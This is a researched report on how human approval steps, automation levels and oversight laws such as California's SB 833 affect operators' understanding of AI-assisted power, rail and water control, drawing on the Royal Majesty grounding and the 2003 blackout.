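# Human approval steps and operator understanding in AI-controlled critical infrastructure

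## What does an operator approve when AI helps run power, water or transport?

Critical infrastructure means the systems that a society needs from hour to hour, such as electricity grids, water supply and railways. People in control rooms run these systems remotely through operational technology, the computers and devices that monitor and control physical equipment such as breakers, pumps and signals. Much of this work has been automatic for decades, and companies are now adding artificial intelligence (AI) software that forecasts demand, searches for a good plan or, in a few places, issues commands. As they do, the work of the operator, the person responsible for the running system, shifts from controlling the equipment toward supervising the software. Researchers who study people in cockpits and control rooms have long worried that such supervisors lose track of what the automation is doing.

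A common remedy is the approval step, in which the AI proposes an action and waits for the operator to accept or reject it. The hope is that operators who must decide on every action will continue to understand the system. However, Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025) warn in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, a white paper from Idaho National Laboratory, that the move to AI could condition people not to understand the grid on which the AI depends. How much an approval step can help depends on what the operator must know to reject a proposal and how many minutes they have to find it out.

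### Inside a control room

*Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a control room at TenneT, which runs the Dutch high-voltage grid. Koster watched eight operators over two half-shifts and talked with four of them. That is too little to show how often anything happens, but enough to show how the work is done. The desks face a wall of shared displays with maps of each region's lines and substations, the current loading, incoming alarms, graphs of supply and demand, and a rain radar. Each operator has six more screens. A senior operator sits in the middle and handles overloads and strategy for the whole grid, while regular operators each look after a region, including its planned maintenance and routine switching.

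The central software is SCADA/EMS (supervisory control and data acquisition, with an energy management system). It collects measurements, raises alarms and lets an operator run a "study", a calculation of how power would flow under a different configuration. Operators also use the telephone and separate tools for load forecasts, market prices, maintenance schedules and messages to power producers. No single tool gives them all the information they need. Koster saw operators form a theory about why something was happening on the grid and then go from screen to screen to confirm or reject it, which made monitoring a kind of problem-solving.

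Operators deal most often with congestion, when a line or transformer carries about as much power as it safely can, or more. They usually relieve it by switching, which means opening or closing connections in substations so that power takes another path. If that is not enough, they turn to redispatch and pay a producer to change its output. Redispatch takes time because it involves outside companies. French dispatchers have the same two tools, according to *Reinforcement learning for Energies of the future and carbon neutrality* (2022).

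Every change must also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to keep working if any one component fails. In the Dutch grid, where connections have parallel equipment, this leaves about half of the physical capacity for planned use. Koster reports that operators sometimes let the loading reach 100 to 120% of the N-1 limit, which is 50 to 60% of physical capacity. They know that losing the wrong component during that time could cause an overload.

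The time for a decision ranges from almost nothing to a day. Some disturbances need a response within milliseconds, and people are physically too slow for that (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026, *Resilience Meets Autonomy*). *System Integrity Protection Schemes in the Nordics* (2025) lists seven companies' automatic schemes for reconfiguring the grid, cutting off generators or disconnecting customers under dangerous conditions. All seven have schemes that disconnect customers when the grid's frequency becomes unstable. Nobody approves these actions as they happen; any approval came earlier, when engineers set the thresholds.

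An overloaded line usually gives operators more time, since a line in open air cools well and tolerates some excess load for a while. Planning allows still more time. *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites* (2026) reports that in Germany the manual search for a switching plan, one phase of the planning process, takes about 45 minutes, and that Belgian operators try to find a plan in under 30. Redispatch can take hours. The day-ahead plan has the longest horizon, and operators then revise it during the day. *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* (2020) describes one such workflow, with forecasts in five-minute steps over the next few hours. At TenneT, Koster found that new forecasts came only every one to three hours, so a plan can be out of date before it takes effect.

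### What AI does there in 2026

Most AI at grid companies is still some way from controlling equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025), an inventory from ERCOT, which manages about 90% of the electric load in Texas, lists two forecasting tools in use. They forecast battery charge and large flexible loads from two hours to a week ahead. A detector for unusual market prices was still in development, and real-time decision support for operators was listed only as a possible use. The inventory is more than a year old, but more recent reporting describes a similar situation. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reported in October that utilities use AI to prioritise maintenance and forecast demand, and that a lack of auditable outputs holds back wider use. One expert told Wilden that most utilities could not reconstruct what an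 AI system had read and done, or why.

*AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (Larson, 2026) describes a US Department of Energy programme that funds AI to support operators in real time, though these tools are still in development. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) surveys more autonomous AI, which plans and carries out whole sequences of actions, and describes it as "increasingly proposed" for power systems and similar fields. The claim in *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) that AI is becoming essential to managing the energy grid therefore fits forecasting better than control.

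There are exceptions, including two in the power sector that differ sharply. One is TenneT's GridOptions, an advisory tool. It uses forecast data to search for switching plans up to 24 hours ahead and offers operators several plans with different trade-offs. *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025) explains that the tool presents evidence for and against a range of options, rather than one recommendation to accept or reject. The operator chooses a plan and does the switching.

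*Power Grid Topology Control* (2026) calls GridOptions the first decision-support tool for such switching in real control rooms. Koster, who saw it in a control room, describes an early-stage program that operators consult to compare its options with their own judgement. Both descriptions can be right. In *GridOptions Tool* (2024), the developers report that the tool's plans improve significantly on the strategies operators already knew. This is the developers' own comparison of the quality of the plans, and it does not show what operators understand after using them.

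Swissgrid, which runs the Swiss transmission grid, instead automated the activation of control energy, the power that a grid company calls on at short notice to keep generation and consumption equal. According to Steiner's *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, an article on the company's site, the first version of the tool only gave advice. Operators were sceptical and hardly used it, partly because using it took so much time. The company brought interns into the control centre to increase usage, and between January and May 2025 it turned the tool into an autopilot. The software now selects the cheapest suitable offers and activates them without operators' approval, while operators keep an overview and regularly check the results.

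Steiner describes this as both productive operation and a successful "pilot application", but gives no count of errors or operator interventions. Swissgrid moved directly from advice that operators had little time to consider to automatic action, without a stage in which operators had to approve the AI's choice.

In transport, the German rail infrastructure company DB InfraGO has a tool called ADA-PMB that advises train dispatchers, who decide which train goes first when two need the same track. Recommendations arrive every minute and the dispatcher decides whether to accept them, according to Railway Gazette's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. Zieger and Richta (2025), who work for the company, described the tool as a pilot in May 2025. Trackopedia's *Latest news on railway lines, railway infrastructure, track technology* lists regions where it now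 runs, including the Frankfurt area and the line from Munich to Lindau.

Railway Gazette says the existing safety systems carry out the final checks on that decision, while Trackopedia says the dispatcher or service controller does the safety check. The two outlets also give different dates for moving the advice from a separate display into the dispatchers' own screens (December 2026 in one, the end of 2027 in the other). Deutsche Bahn's *Artificial intelligence at DB* reports that the company is extending a second tool, which does similar work for suburban trains, to the Rhine-Main and Munich networks after a pilot in Stuttgart. This tool also gives recommendations to staff.

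For water, Sharma and Pursiainen mention crawling robots, drones and underwater vehicles that inspect structures and spare people dangerous visits. These examples do not show what a water operator does when AI proposes changing a pump speed or closing a valve, or whether such a system advises, waits for approval or acts alone. Findings from power and rail apply to water only by analogy.

### From advice to autonomy in ten levels

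In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studying remote-controlled undersea vehicles, set out a ten-level scale for dividing decisions between a person and a computer. Later researchers simplified the wording, roughly as follows.

| Level | What the computer does | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help; the person decides and acts | Manual control |
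| 2 | Offers the full set of options | |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | GridOptions |
| 4 | Suggests one option | ADA-PMB, roughly |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves | Management by consent |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts | Management by exception |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person | Swissgrid's autopilot, roughly |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person on request | |
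| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for it | |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person | |

Under management by consent, the automation acts only after the operator agrees. If the operator is busy with something else and doesn't respond, the proposal waits and the overload persists. Under management by exception, the automation acts unless the operator stops it, so the switches move even if the operator hasn't responded.

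Sharma and Pursiainen make nearly the same distinction in different terms. They call a person whose approval is a mandatory part of the decision a gatekeeper "in the loop", and a person who can interrupt a running system a supervisor "on the loop". They recommend a gatekeeper for restoring service and reconfiguring a network, where an error can do major harm, and a supervisor for steady operation. Their paper argues for this recommendation but includes no experiment to support it. The recommendation matches a common intuition, and laws and operating rules sometimes fix the level of human involvement in advance.

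None of the power and rail tools above is at level 5. Swissgrid's software acts and people review, while the other tools advise and people do the rest. Waymo's driverless taxis come closer, since a car sometimes prompts remote staff to confirm its reading of a situation. For control rooms, people recommend a true approval step, but it doesn't yet have a long operating record, which is one reason so much of the evidence about it comes from older aviation experiments.

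A single number also doesn't show how automation varies between steps. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish four steps, each of which a system can automate to a different degree: gathering information, combining it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. GridOptions, for example, does much of the searching but none of the switching. An operator at level 5 could have full authority over the last step after doing almost nothing in the first three.

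### Three parts of understanding

An operator's "understanding" of an automated system can mean at least three things. One is situation awareness, which the American human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined as perceiving the state of the system, grasping what it means and projecting what will happen next. A grid operator, for example, might see that a line is at 95% of its limit, know that losing a neighbouring line would overload it, and expect the wind to make matters worse by four o'clock.

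An operator may also have a mental model of the AI, meaning a working idea of how it behaves and why. Leyli-abadi and colleagues distinguish the operator's model of the grid from the operator's knowledge of what the AI can and cannot do. An operator with a good model of the AI would know, for instance, that it favours plans with few switching actions, or that it treats producers' declared schedules as accurate.

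The operator also needs practised skill for takeover, which means resuming control without the AI's help. The operator then has to devise a switching plan, test it and carry it out while alarms are sounding.

An operator can keep one of these parts while losing another, because they decay at different speeds and different activities renew them. Situation awareness can be out of date within minutes as flows change, but a careful look at the screens and a few studies may restore it. The operator's model of the AI becomes wrong when a supplier retrains the software, or when the operator has only seen it handle easy days, and watching the grid closely does not correct it. Skill fades more slowly, through lack of practice, and takes the longest to rebuild. As a rough guide to how long, *Towards an AI assistant for power grid operators* reports that an operator who moves to a different system can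 need months of training to learn it.

An operator who carefully reads every proposal for two years might know the state of the grid at any moment and still be unable to build a plan alone. A veteran just back from leave could build a plan but would not know the grid's current state, at least for the first half hour. A tool's design can also support one part of an operator's understanding more than another. Leyli-abadi and colleagues, one of whom works at TenneT, write that GridOptions mainly supports the decision at hand and that its current version does not directly address operators' learning.

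### One proposal, from forecast to switching

The following composite case shows what an approval involves when a grid operator receives AI proposals to switch lines and shift generation. The control room and the remedies are those Koster observed at TenneT, the AI's part comes from two research systems that their developers tested in simulation, and the figures are illustrative.

Early in the afternoon, a new forecast shows a line reaching 110% of its N-1 limit at four o'clock, and the AI starts searching for a remedy. In *Power Grid Congestion Management via Topology Optimization with AlphaZero* (2022), the software searches a tree of possible switching actions, using a method borrowed from game-playing programs. A trained network guides the search towards promising branches to find combinations that should return the grid to a safe state. *Reinforcement Learning Based Power Grid Day-Ahead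 Planning and AI-Assisted Control* (2023) adds changes in generation, known as redispatch, with a single setting for the balance between switching and redispatch. In its simulations, combining the two left less congestion than redispatch alone.

The operator now sees a proposal to open the coupler that joins two halves of a substation, move one line to the other half, and reduce output at a nearby plant by 30 megawatts. The screen shows the projected effect on the grid beside the proposal. In the research system, the operator picks from a ranked list of proposals and can simulate each one first. With an approval step, the operator only accepts or rejects the top-ranked proposal.

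An operator may need to check several things before approving a proposed change to the grid. The operator can run a new N-1 study to see whether the new configuration would survive the loss of any single component. Voltage, short-circuit currents and dynamic stability may need separate studies, because checking all of them for every candidate takes too much computing. The system in *Transmission Topology Optimization using accelerated MapElites*, for example, checks only static security and relies on operators for any further studies. The operator can also check the maintenance schedule to see whether a crew is working in the substation. The price forecast matters too, because producers may cut their output without being asked when prices fall, so it could be best to wait.

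If the operator approves, the regional operator receives the switching sequence and coordinates with staff on site before any switching starts. The producer receives the request to reduce output. At TenneT, a producer may refuse while the grid is in its "alert" state, and operators can then offer a buy-out, but in an emergency the producer has to comply. The switching may be complete before the producer has replied. The grid is then temporarily in neither its original state nor the planned one, and the operator has to monitor it.

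An operator who approves a change to a few switches therefore also accepts the forecast behind the proposal, the AI's picture of the grid, the cost and the fact that some checks were not run.

Koster observed an overload, with no AI proposal involved, that shows how much can depend on the first of these. A line rose to 110% of its limit although the forecast had shown no congestion. At 120%, alarms confirmed that the overload was serious. The senior operator came up with two ways to reroute the power and tested both in SCADA, but neither was enough. Redispatch would take too long, so the operator isolated a section of the grid. This ended the overload but sacrificed N-1 security, so the operator then arranged 50 megawatts of redispatch with two producers as the lasting solution. While waiting for it to take effect, the operator looked for the cause by comparing declared production with live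 measurements, and found that a plant that had declared 0 megawatts was producing 70.

An AI using the same declared schedules would also have started from zero, and an operator who approved its proposal without making that comparison would have approved that starting value too.

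## How do supervisors lose track of an automated system?

The senior operator at TenneT found the undeclared 70 megawatts because they were handling the overload and wanted to know its cause. People who supervise automation look for causes less often. Researchers still start from the explanation that Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, gave in *Ironies of Automation* (1983). The paper is about process plants, with some examples from cockpits.

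Designers automate whatever they can specify and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the automation and take over when it fails. Both tasks require up-to-date knowledge of the process, which people mostly get by controlling it. An operator who isn't already in control therefore can't do them well.

If a computer can weigh more factors than an operator, and do it faster, the operator can't verify in real time that it is following its rules correctly. The operator can only judge whether a decision looks acceptable. Yet the company may have installed the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for that decision. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and an approval step gives the operator nearly the same one. The argument in *Ironies of Automation* is based on other people's studies and on experience in plants, so it explains how understanding could fail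 but doesn't measure how often it does.

### How the loss happens

The simplest way supervisors lose track of an automated system is by watching it less. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not watch a display effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happened on it. The figure may not apply directly to a grid control room, where telephones ring and forecasts change, but a supervisor's job there still includes catching rare faults. Plants therefore rely on alarms to detect problems, and Bainbridge asks who will notice when the alarm system stops working.

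If a system has worked well for months, each check takes time and finds nothing, so operators who look less often aren't necessarily lazy. Having operators keep a written log is a classic way to force attention, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. They might also click "accept" without noticing what they are approving.

Supervisors also lose the feedback that comes from their own actions. Someone who opens a valve expects the flow to rise by a certain amount and often sees within seconds whether it does, so each action tests what they believe about the plant. According to Bainbridge, operators keep in their heads the results of predictions and decisions they have already made, rather than raw readings, and these take time to build up. Operators of manual plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before taking over, to get a feel for the process.

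A supervisor who takes over suddenly is unprepared. If the readings then swing, the supervisor will find it hard to tell whether the plant has a fault or their own adjustment was clumsy. This is part of the out-of-the-loop problem, in which people who have been supervising a system take over more slowly and less well. Endsley and Kiris tested this in a 1995 experiment.

Handing over control can also help. Bainbridge describes a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when the conditions around the aircraft were abnormal, but more deeply when the aircraft itself had an emergency. In an emergency, the autopilot seems to have freed them to think. Whether automation weakens or improves understanding depends partly on what people do with the attention it frees.

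The automation can also change state without the operator noticing. Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied this in airline cockpits in the 1990s. A cockpit system has many modes, or settings that determine how it responds to a given input. Older equipment generally changed mode when a pilot pressed a button, but newer systems could also change by themselves, for example on reaching a target altitude. A pilot who missed the change would be wrong about the system's current state or goal, and so expect the wrong behaviour. This error is called mode confusion.

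Automatic control can also "camouflage" a developing equipment fault by compensating for it, as Bainbridge pointed out. Suppose a water main starts to leak and an automatic pump speeds up to hold the pressure. The pressure reading stays normal until the pump can go no faster, and by then the leak is large. An operator adjusting the pump by hand would notice that it needed more and more speed. Bainbridge advised that automatic systems should "fail obviously".

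To judge whether an automated system is behaving correctly, an operator also has to know its goal, which the screen often doesn't show. The research system, for example, has one setting for the balance between switching and redispatch. If an engineer changes it overnight, the morning's proposals will look different, and an operator who doesn't know about the change could easily conclude that the grid is in worse condition than it is. Displaying the goal helps only if the operator looks at it, and Bainbridge doubted that operators would watch a display of target values if the computer almost never failed.

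When operators look and act less, the main effect is that they gradually lose situation awareness. Silent changes and hidden goals make their mental model of the automation less accurate, which can happen even when they watch the screens closely.

### The grounding of the Royal Majesty, 1995

The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* left Bermuda for Boston at about noon on 9 June 1995, with 1,509 people on board, and later ran aground. The main account is the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Grounding of the Panamanian Passenger Ship Royal Majesty* (1997). The ship's autopilot used positions from a satellite (GPS) receiver to keep it on a programmed track, without any modern AI.

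At about 12:30 the navigator compared the GPS position with that of Loran-C, an independent system based on radio stations on land. The two positions agreed to within about a mile, which was normal near Bermuda. About 20 minutes later the cable to the GPS antenna came loose. The receiver switched to dead reckoning, estimating the position from the ship's speed and compass heading. Dead reckoning does not account for wind, current or waves, and an east-northeasterly wind and sea were gradually pushing the ship west-southwest.

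The NTSB found that the autopilot was not programmed to check for this change of mode. It treated the estimated position as a measured one and steered to keep the estimate on the track. Its off-track alarm, which the NTSB found set at 200 metres, did not sound because the estimate never strayed that far. Throughout this time, the receiver's screen on the bridge showed the abbreviation "SOL", which signalled that it had no valid satellite position.

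For more than 33 hours the officers believed that the ship was on its track. They plotted its position on the chart every hour, but they took each position from the GPS, so the chart had the same error as the receiver and could not reveal it. Bainbridge's remark about logs applies almost exactly.

Several cues could have alerted the officers to the error on the evening of 10 June. The chief officer, on watch from 16:00, testified that he compared the two systems at 17:00 and 18:00 and that Loran-C put the ship about a mile southeast of the GPS position. The navigator expected a difference of about 500 metres closer to the American coast, so even a mile deserved attention. The testimony is hard to reconcile with the ship's drift, which was west-southwest and reached 17 miles a few hours later.

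At about 18:45 the chief officer saw an object on radar roughly where he expected the buoy at the entrance to the Boston traffic lanes. He took it for that buoy, but it was a different one, and glare from the setting sun prevented him from checking by eye. When the master telephoned at about 19:30, the chief officer said the ship had passed the entrance buoy. Nobody had seen it, but the master didn't ask about that and the chief officer didn't mention it. At 20:00 the chief officer handed over the watch without describing how he had identified the buoy.

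The second officer took over and reduced the radar's range from 12 miles to 6. At about 20:30 a lookout reported a yellow light to port, and soon afterwards both lookouts reported high red lights. The second officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing more. Shortly after, the master came to the bridge and checked the chart and the radar map, which showed the ship within 200 metres of its track. Nobody told him about the lights. At about 21:45 he asked whether the second officer had seen the next buoy, and the second officer said yes. The second officer later testified that he had not seen it and had relied on the GPS to conclude that the ship was where it should be.

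According to Professional Mariner's *Automated out of the loop and onto a shoal*, a lookout reported "blue and white water dead ahead" in the last minutes, and the second officer again took no action. The ship ran aground at about 22:25, ten miles east of Nantucket Island. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. A plot of the Loran-C data confirmed the ship's actual position only after the grounding.

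The NTSB named the officers' overreliance on the automation as one part of the probable cause. It also blamed the cruise line's training, the second officer's failure to act on the cues, and the design of the bridge equipment. The NTSB noted that the receiver's output should have identified its mode, but nobody had set it up to do so. The officers might have caught the error if they had been more attentive, or if they had received a clear warning that the position was now an estimate.

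An approval step would probably not have helped much. If an officer had had to approve each of the autopilot's course corrections, every one would have looked right, because the screen showed the ship on its track and the correction kept it there. Approving headings would have directed the officer's attention to the heading, when the officer needed to doubt the position.

### The North American blackout, 2003

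On 14 August 2003 a blackout hit an area with about 50 million people in the United States and Canada, and parts of it had no power for four days. The tools that failed were conventional control-room software, and modern AI played no part. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traced the start of the blackout to Ohio, where the utility FirstEnergy ran part of the grid. A regional coordinator in Indiana, the Midwest ISO, was responsible for monitoring FirstEnergy and its neighbours.

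The software trouble began at the coordinator, which used a state estimator, a program that combines many measurements into one consistent picture of the flows and voltages on a grid. Other software uses that picture to test what would happen if a line failed. At about 12:15 the estimator stopped producing a usable result because its data on one line were wrong. An analyst turned off its automatic runs to fix the problem and forgot to turn them back on. When staff noticed, the estimator failed again because it lacked the status of another line. It did not return to full automatic operation until about 16:04.

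FirstEnergy's alarm and logging software failed at about 14:14, and the company's operators received no warning. They were used to learning from alarms when a line went out of service, but now no alarm would sound whatever happened.

The grid was still within its operating limits shortly before 15:05, according to BTW Media's summary of the official chronology. At 15:05:41 a high-voltage line touched a tree and disconnected. Two more lines disconnected at about 15:32 and 15:41. Each loss pushed more power onto the remaining lines. The operators thought their grid was in order. They didn't know that the three lines were out, so they "took no action" that might have contained the outage, as the Los Angeles Times' *Task Force Reports on Failures Behind Blackout* put it.

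The operators' best cue was a phone call at 14:32 from the neighbouring utility, American Electric Power, asking about a shared line that had briefly disconnected and reconnected. FirstEnergy's operators had seen no alarm. The neighbour called again at 15:19 to confirm the event, and the operator replied that with no alarms they saw no problem. By then the first of the three lines had been out for almost 15 minutes, and the shared line would later be the third to fail. The operators took the lack of alarms as a sign that the grid was sound, but it showed only that the alarm software wasn't issuing any. Checking the neighbour's report against other readings could have revealed the mistake.

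More calls came in over the next half hour, including from staff at a nuclear plant who were worried about its voltage. Around 15:42, an operator told the company's computer staff that something was wrong with the system. At 16:05:57 another major line disconnected, and the failures soon spread too fast for anyone to stop them. Investigators concluded that FirstEnergy could have prevented the blackout by disconnecting part of its system in the Cleveland area, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout*.

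The blackout had causes beyond broken software. NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), a report by the North American grid's reliability organisation, attributes the blackout to the decisions and inaction of people and companies, and rejects explanations such as "the alarm processor failed". The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force listed poor situational awareness alongside poor understanding of the system, poor tree trimming and poor support from the coordinators. Better-informed operators would have had about an hour to act, but there would still have been overgrown trees under the lines.

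In this accident the automation proposed nothing, so operators had nothing to approve. If an AI tool had been making proposals from outdated grid data, its plans could have been sensible for conditions that had since changed. An approval step gives operators a reason to examine a proposal, but it does little to help during the hours when the software proposes nothing because it has also failed to detect the problem.

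### Does more automation mean less understanding?

Accident reports can show how people lost track of a system, but investigators rarely write reports when supervisors keep up. To find out whether people generally understand a system less when more of it is automated, researchers have to compare people working with different levels of automation.

In 2014 Linda Onnasch and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared people's results with different versions of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment from least to most automated. A version ranked higher if it took over a later step in the work, such as choosing an action rather than only analysing information, or if it did more of a given step. They then calculated how closely this ranking matched the ranking of people's results, using Kendall's tau, a correlation that runs from −1 to +1. A value of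 +1 means that every increase in automation went with a higher result, and 0 means no consistent pattern.

| What the experiments measured | Number of studies | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | +0.51 |
| Performance after people had to take over | 9 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |
| Workload that participants reported | 12 | −0.24 |

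More automation tended to improve normal performance and reduce workload, but people had poorer situation awareness and did worse when the automation failed. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

The result for awareness matters most here, but it is not very secure. Five of the 11 studies found a loss, four found no effect and two found an improvement, and the average was only just statistically significant. The method also counted large and small differences equally if both were statistically significant, so the correlations describe how consistent the pattern was, not how much understanding people lost.

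The pattern was much stronger in the six studies that compared automation that only helps people assess a situation with automation that also helps them select an action. There, the correlation with performance after takeover was −0.90, although this figure comes from six studies at most. It suggests that choosing the action does more than other parts of the work to keep people able to take over. Under management by consent, the AI chooses and the operator agrees, so an approval step falls into the riskier category. However, these experiments did not test approval steps in control rooms, and their automation predates current AI.

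Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who run experiments in realistic process-control simulators, questioned whether the finding applied to complex professional work. In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design* (2018), they pointed out that only four of the 18 studies used participants who were not students. Three of those four measured situation awareness, and none found that it changed with automation. The only one that measured takeover found no effect either. This is a good reason not to apply laboratory results directly to a control room. But some of these studies were very small (one had six participants) and could easily have missed a real effect.

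### The dispute over the nuclear simulator

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested the prediction with eight licensed nuclear crews in a full-scope simulator. Each crew worked through realistic tasks with a computerised procedure system under four conditions, one manual and three with increasing automation. During the tasks, a relief valve failed to close, and the crew had to recognise the failure and deal with it.

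Under the lumberjack effect, crews with more automation would have poorer awareness and handle the failure worse. Instead, measured awareness rose with automation, and the rise was large by the researchers' statistics. They found that automation had no effect on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. They concluded that designers should be cautious about applying the lumberjack effect to complex work.

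Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, who conducted the meta-analysis, raised five objections in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*. The most important is that the valve in the simulator was faulty, but the procedure system supporting the crew was not. A system that helps people manage faults may well help them more when it does more, as long as it works. The lumberjack effect is about what happens when the support itself fails, for example by recommending a wrong step.

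This objection narrows what the experiment can show, but the experiment is still relevant because operators deal with faulty equipment far more often than with faulty software. The two accidents also differed from the experiment in that the GPS receiver and the Ohio alarms failed quietly. In the experiment, the procedure system could not go on to its next step when the valve stuck, so the crew had a visible sign of trouble. That comes close to Bainbridge's advice that automation should fail obviously.

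Wickens and colleagues also objected to how awareness was measured. After each scenario, crew members rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared their ratings with those of experts. But a person can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. FirstEnergy's operators knew that their high-voltage lines were important but didn't know that three of the lines were out, and a questionnaire about importance might not have detected that.

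The other objections concern the study's design and interpretation. Eight crews may be too few to reveal a difference in how they handled the failure. The experiment did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off between routine performance and handling the failure. In their own ratings, crews also reported more out-of-the-loop problems as automation increased, which fits the lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning gave these ratings little weight because the crews' performance did not also decline.

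The researchers defended their conclusion in *The Harder They Fall* (2020). To address the objection about sample size, they added data from two more scenarios in the same series of experiments, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. This makes the small sample a less likely explanation for the result. It doesn't resolve the objection about the type of failure tested, because more data on how crews handle plant faults can't show how they cope when the procedure system misleads them.

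A railway experiment gives some support to the more favourable view of automation. Balfe and colleagues' *Impact of Automation* compared several levels of automation in simulated rail signalling. Perceived workload fell as automation increased, during both normal and disrupted traffic, and performance varied least from person to person at the highest level of automation. But signallers can perform consistently while the automation does most of the work, so these results are weak evidence of what they would understand without it.

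Researchers agree that automation can leave people out of touch in some circumstances, but in 2024 they still disagreed about whether the degree of automation predicts this for trained crews. An experiment to settle the question would need to have licensed operators work at several levels of automation, have the support system give them a wrong instruction without warning, and measure whether they know the actual state of the plant at that moment. Neither the meta-analysis nor the nuclear study did this.

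## What do laws and operating rules require a person to approve?

Lawmakers and regulators have started writing rules on human oversight before researchers have settled that dispute. Their rules contain three separate duties, though people often call all of them "a human in the loop". An approval duty requires a person to approve each action before the AI takes it. An intervention duty lets the AI act alone, as long as a person can stop it or reverse its actions. A competence duty requires the company to employ people who know the system and the AI well enough to oversee them.

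A company can meet some of these duties without meeting the others. If it hired a temporary worker to click "accept" on every switching plan, it would meet an approval duty but not a competence duty. If it instead had an expert crew watch an autopilot with an off switch, no one would approve the autopilot's actions, but the company would meet the other two duties.

### California's SB 833

The clearest attempt to require approval was SB 833, a bill that California state senator Jerry McNerney introduced in February 2025. Its last amended text, reproduced in the AGORA database of AI legislation as *California SB 833* (2025), applied to AI and simpler automated decision systems that help run critical infrastructure or control access to it. It covered many sectors, including dams, energy, transport and water.

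However, the bill would have applied only to state agencies, and its term "operator" meant the agency, not the person in the control room. It would have covered the Department of Water Resources, which runs the pumps and canals of the State Water Project, but not the investor-owned utilities that deliver most of California's electricity. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 833* (2025), an analysis for legislators, gives AI forecasting at CAISO, the state's main grid manager, as an example of AI in infrastructure. CAISO is a non-profit corporation, so the bill probably wouldn't have covered its control room either.

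By 1 July 2026, each agency using such a system had to ensure that a human monitored it in real time. The law also required management by consent, meaning that a human had to review and approve "any plan or action" the AI proposed before the system carried it out.

The words "plan or action" gave agencies a lot of discretion. If an AI schedules a pumping station for the next 24 hours, a person could approve the whole schedule in the evening or approve each pump start as it comes up. Either would seem to satisfy the text, but the person would look at the water levels once with the first method and might look at them thirty times with the second.

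The bill was also vague about who had to give approval. It required each agency to appoint at least one employee as "oversight personnel" to administer the arrangement. That employee had to take annual training in AI safety protocols and risk management, but did not have to be the person who gave the approvals. An agency could have trained a compliance manager and left the approvals to shift workers who had never taken the course.

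The bill required someone to monitor the AI's operations, but it did not explicitly require that person to intervene or require the agency to provide a way to stop the operations. Most agencies would presumably have provided one. Bainbridge's vigilance studies also suggest that people are bad at continuous monitoring.

### The "substantially disruptive" exception

An agency did not need prior approval if its oversight personnel decided that requiring it would be "substantially disruptive to the operation of the covered AI system". In that case, the agency had to review the AI's actions periodically for accuracy and reliability. In its analysis, the committee defends the exception as giving each agency flexibility to suit its circumstances.

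Some exception to human approval was necessary. For example, the analysis mentions a California transport department pilot in which AI adjusts traffic signals using live traffic data, and nobody could usefully approve every adjustment.

But the exception depended on whether approval would disrupt the AI's operation, not on whether a delay would endanger the public. An approval step is more disruptive to a system that acts more often, so the busiest systems would have qualified most easily. Supervisors also have the most trouble following what these systems do. An agency could have used the exception for a system that adjusts pumps every few minutes, even if a short wait would only have raised the electricity bill.

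The employees who ran the oversight arrangement also decided whether the exception applied, and the bill set no minimum frequency for the reviews. The bill had no intermediate option, such as giving an operator two minutes to veto an action, so an agency could go directly from management by consent to automatic action with a later check. The duty to monitor in real time remained.

To catch problems, oversight personnel had to assess each year whether the agency complied, how well and how safely the AI performed, and what risks it posed, including events that could cause mass casualties or more than $500,000 in property damage. They also had to identify any changes the oversight arrangement needed and send a summary to the state's Department of Technology. The assessment did not have to cover how often people rejected proposals, how long they spent on each one, or what they knew about the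 system when they approved a proposal, so someone who approved everything unread for a year could have gone unnoticed.

### Why people supported and opposed the California bills

McNerney argued that California had no standard approach to human oversight of AI in infrastructure, and that this led to inconsistent safety practices. Oakland Privacy, an advocacy group, wrote that "trial and error is not an option" with such systems and that an accident would cost far more than the bill. Transparency Coalition.ai supported the bill as a way to keep human judgement central.

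Industry groups led by TechNet opposed the bill, mainly because an earlier version required companies and agencies to report AI incidents. They objected that the reports could expose confidential data and that the triggers for reporting were vague. McNerney removed that requirement, which, according to the committee's analysis, seemed to resolve the opponents' main concern. The analysis records no argument from either side about whether a person who approves an AI's proposals would understand them.

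SB 833 passed the Senate 37–0 in June 2025 and the Assembly's privacy committee 15–0 in July. It then stalled in the Assembly's appropriations committee. According to LegiScan's *CA SB833* (2025), the committee put the bill on its suspense file, a holding list for bills with significant costs, on 20 August and postponed a further hearing on 29 August. LegiScan lists no later action.

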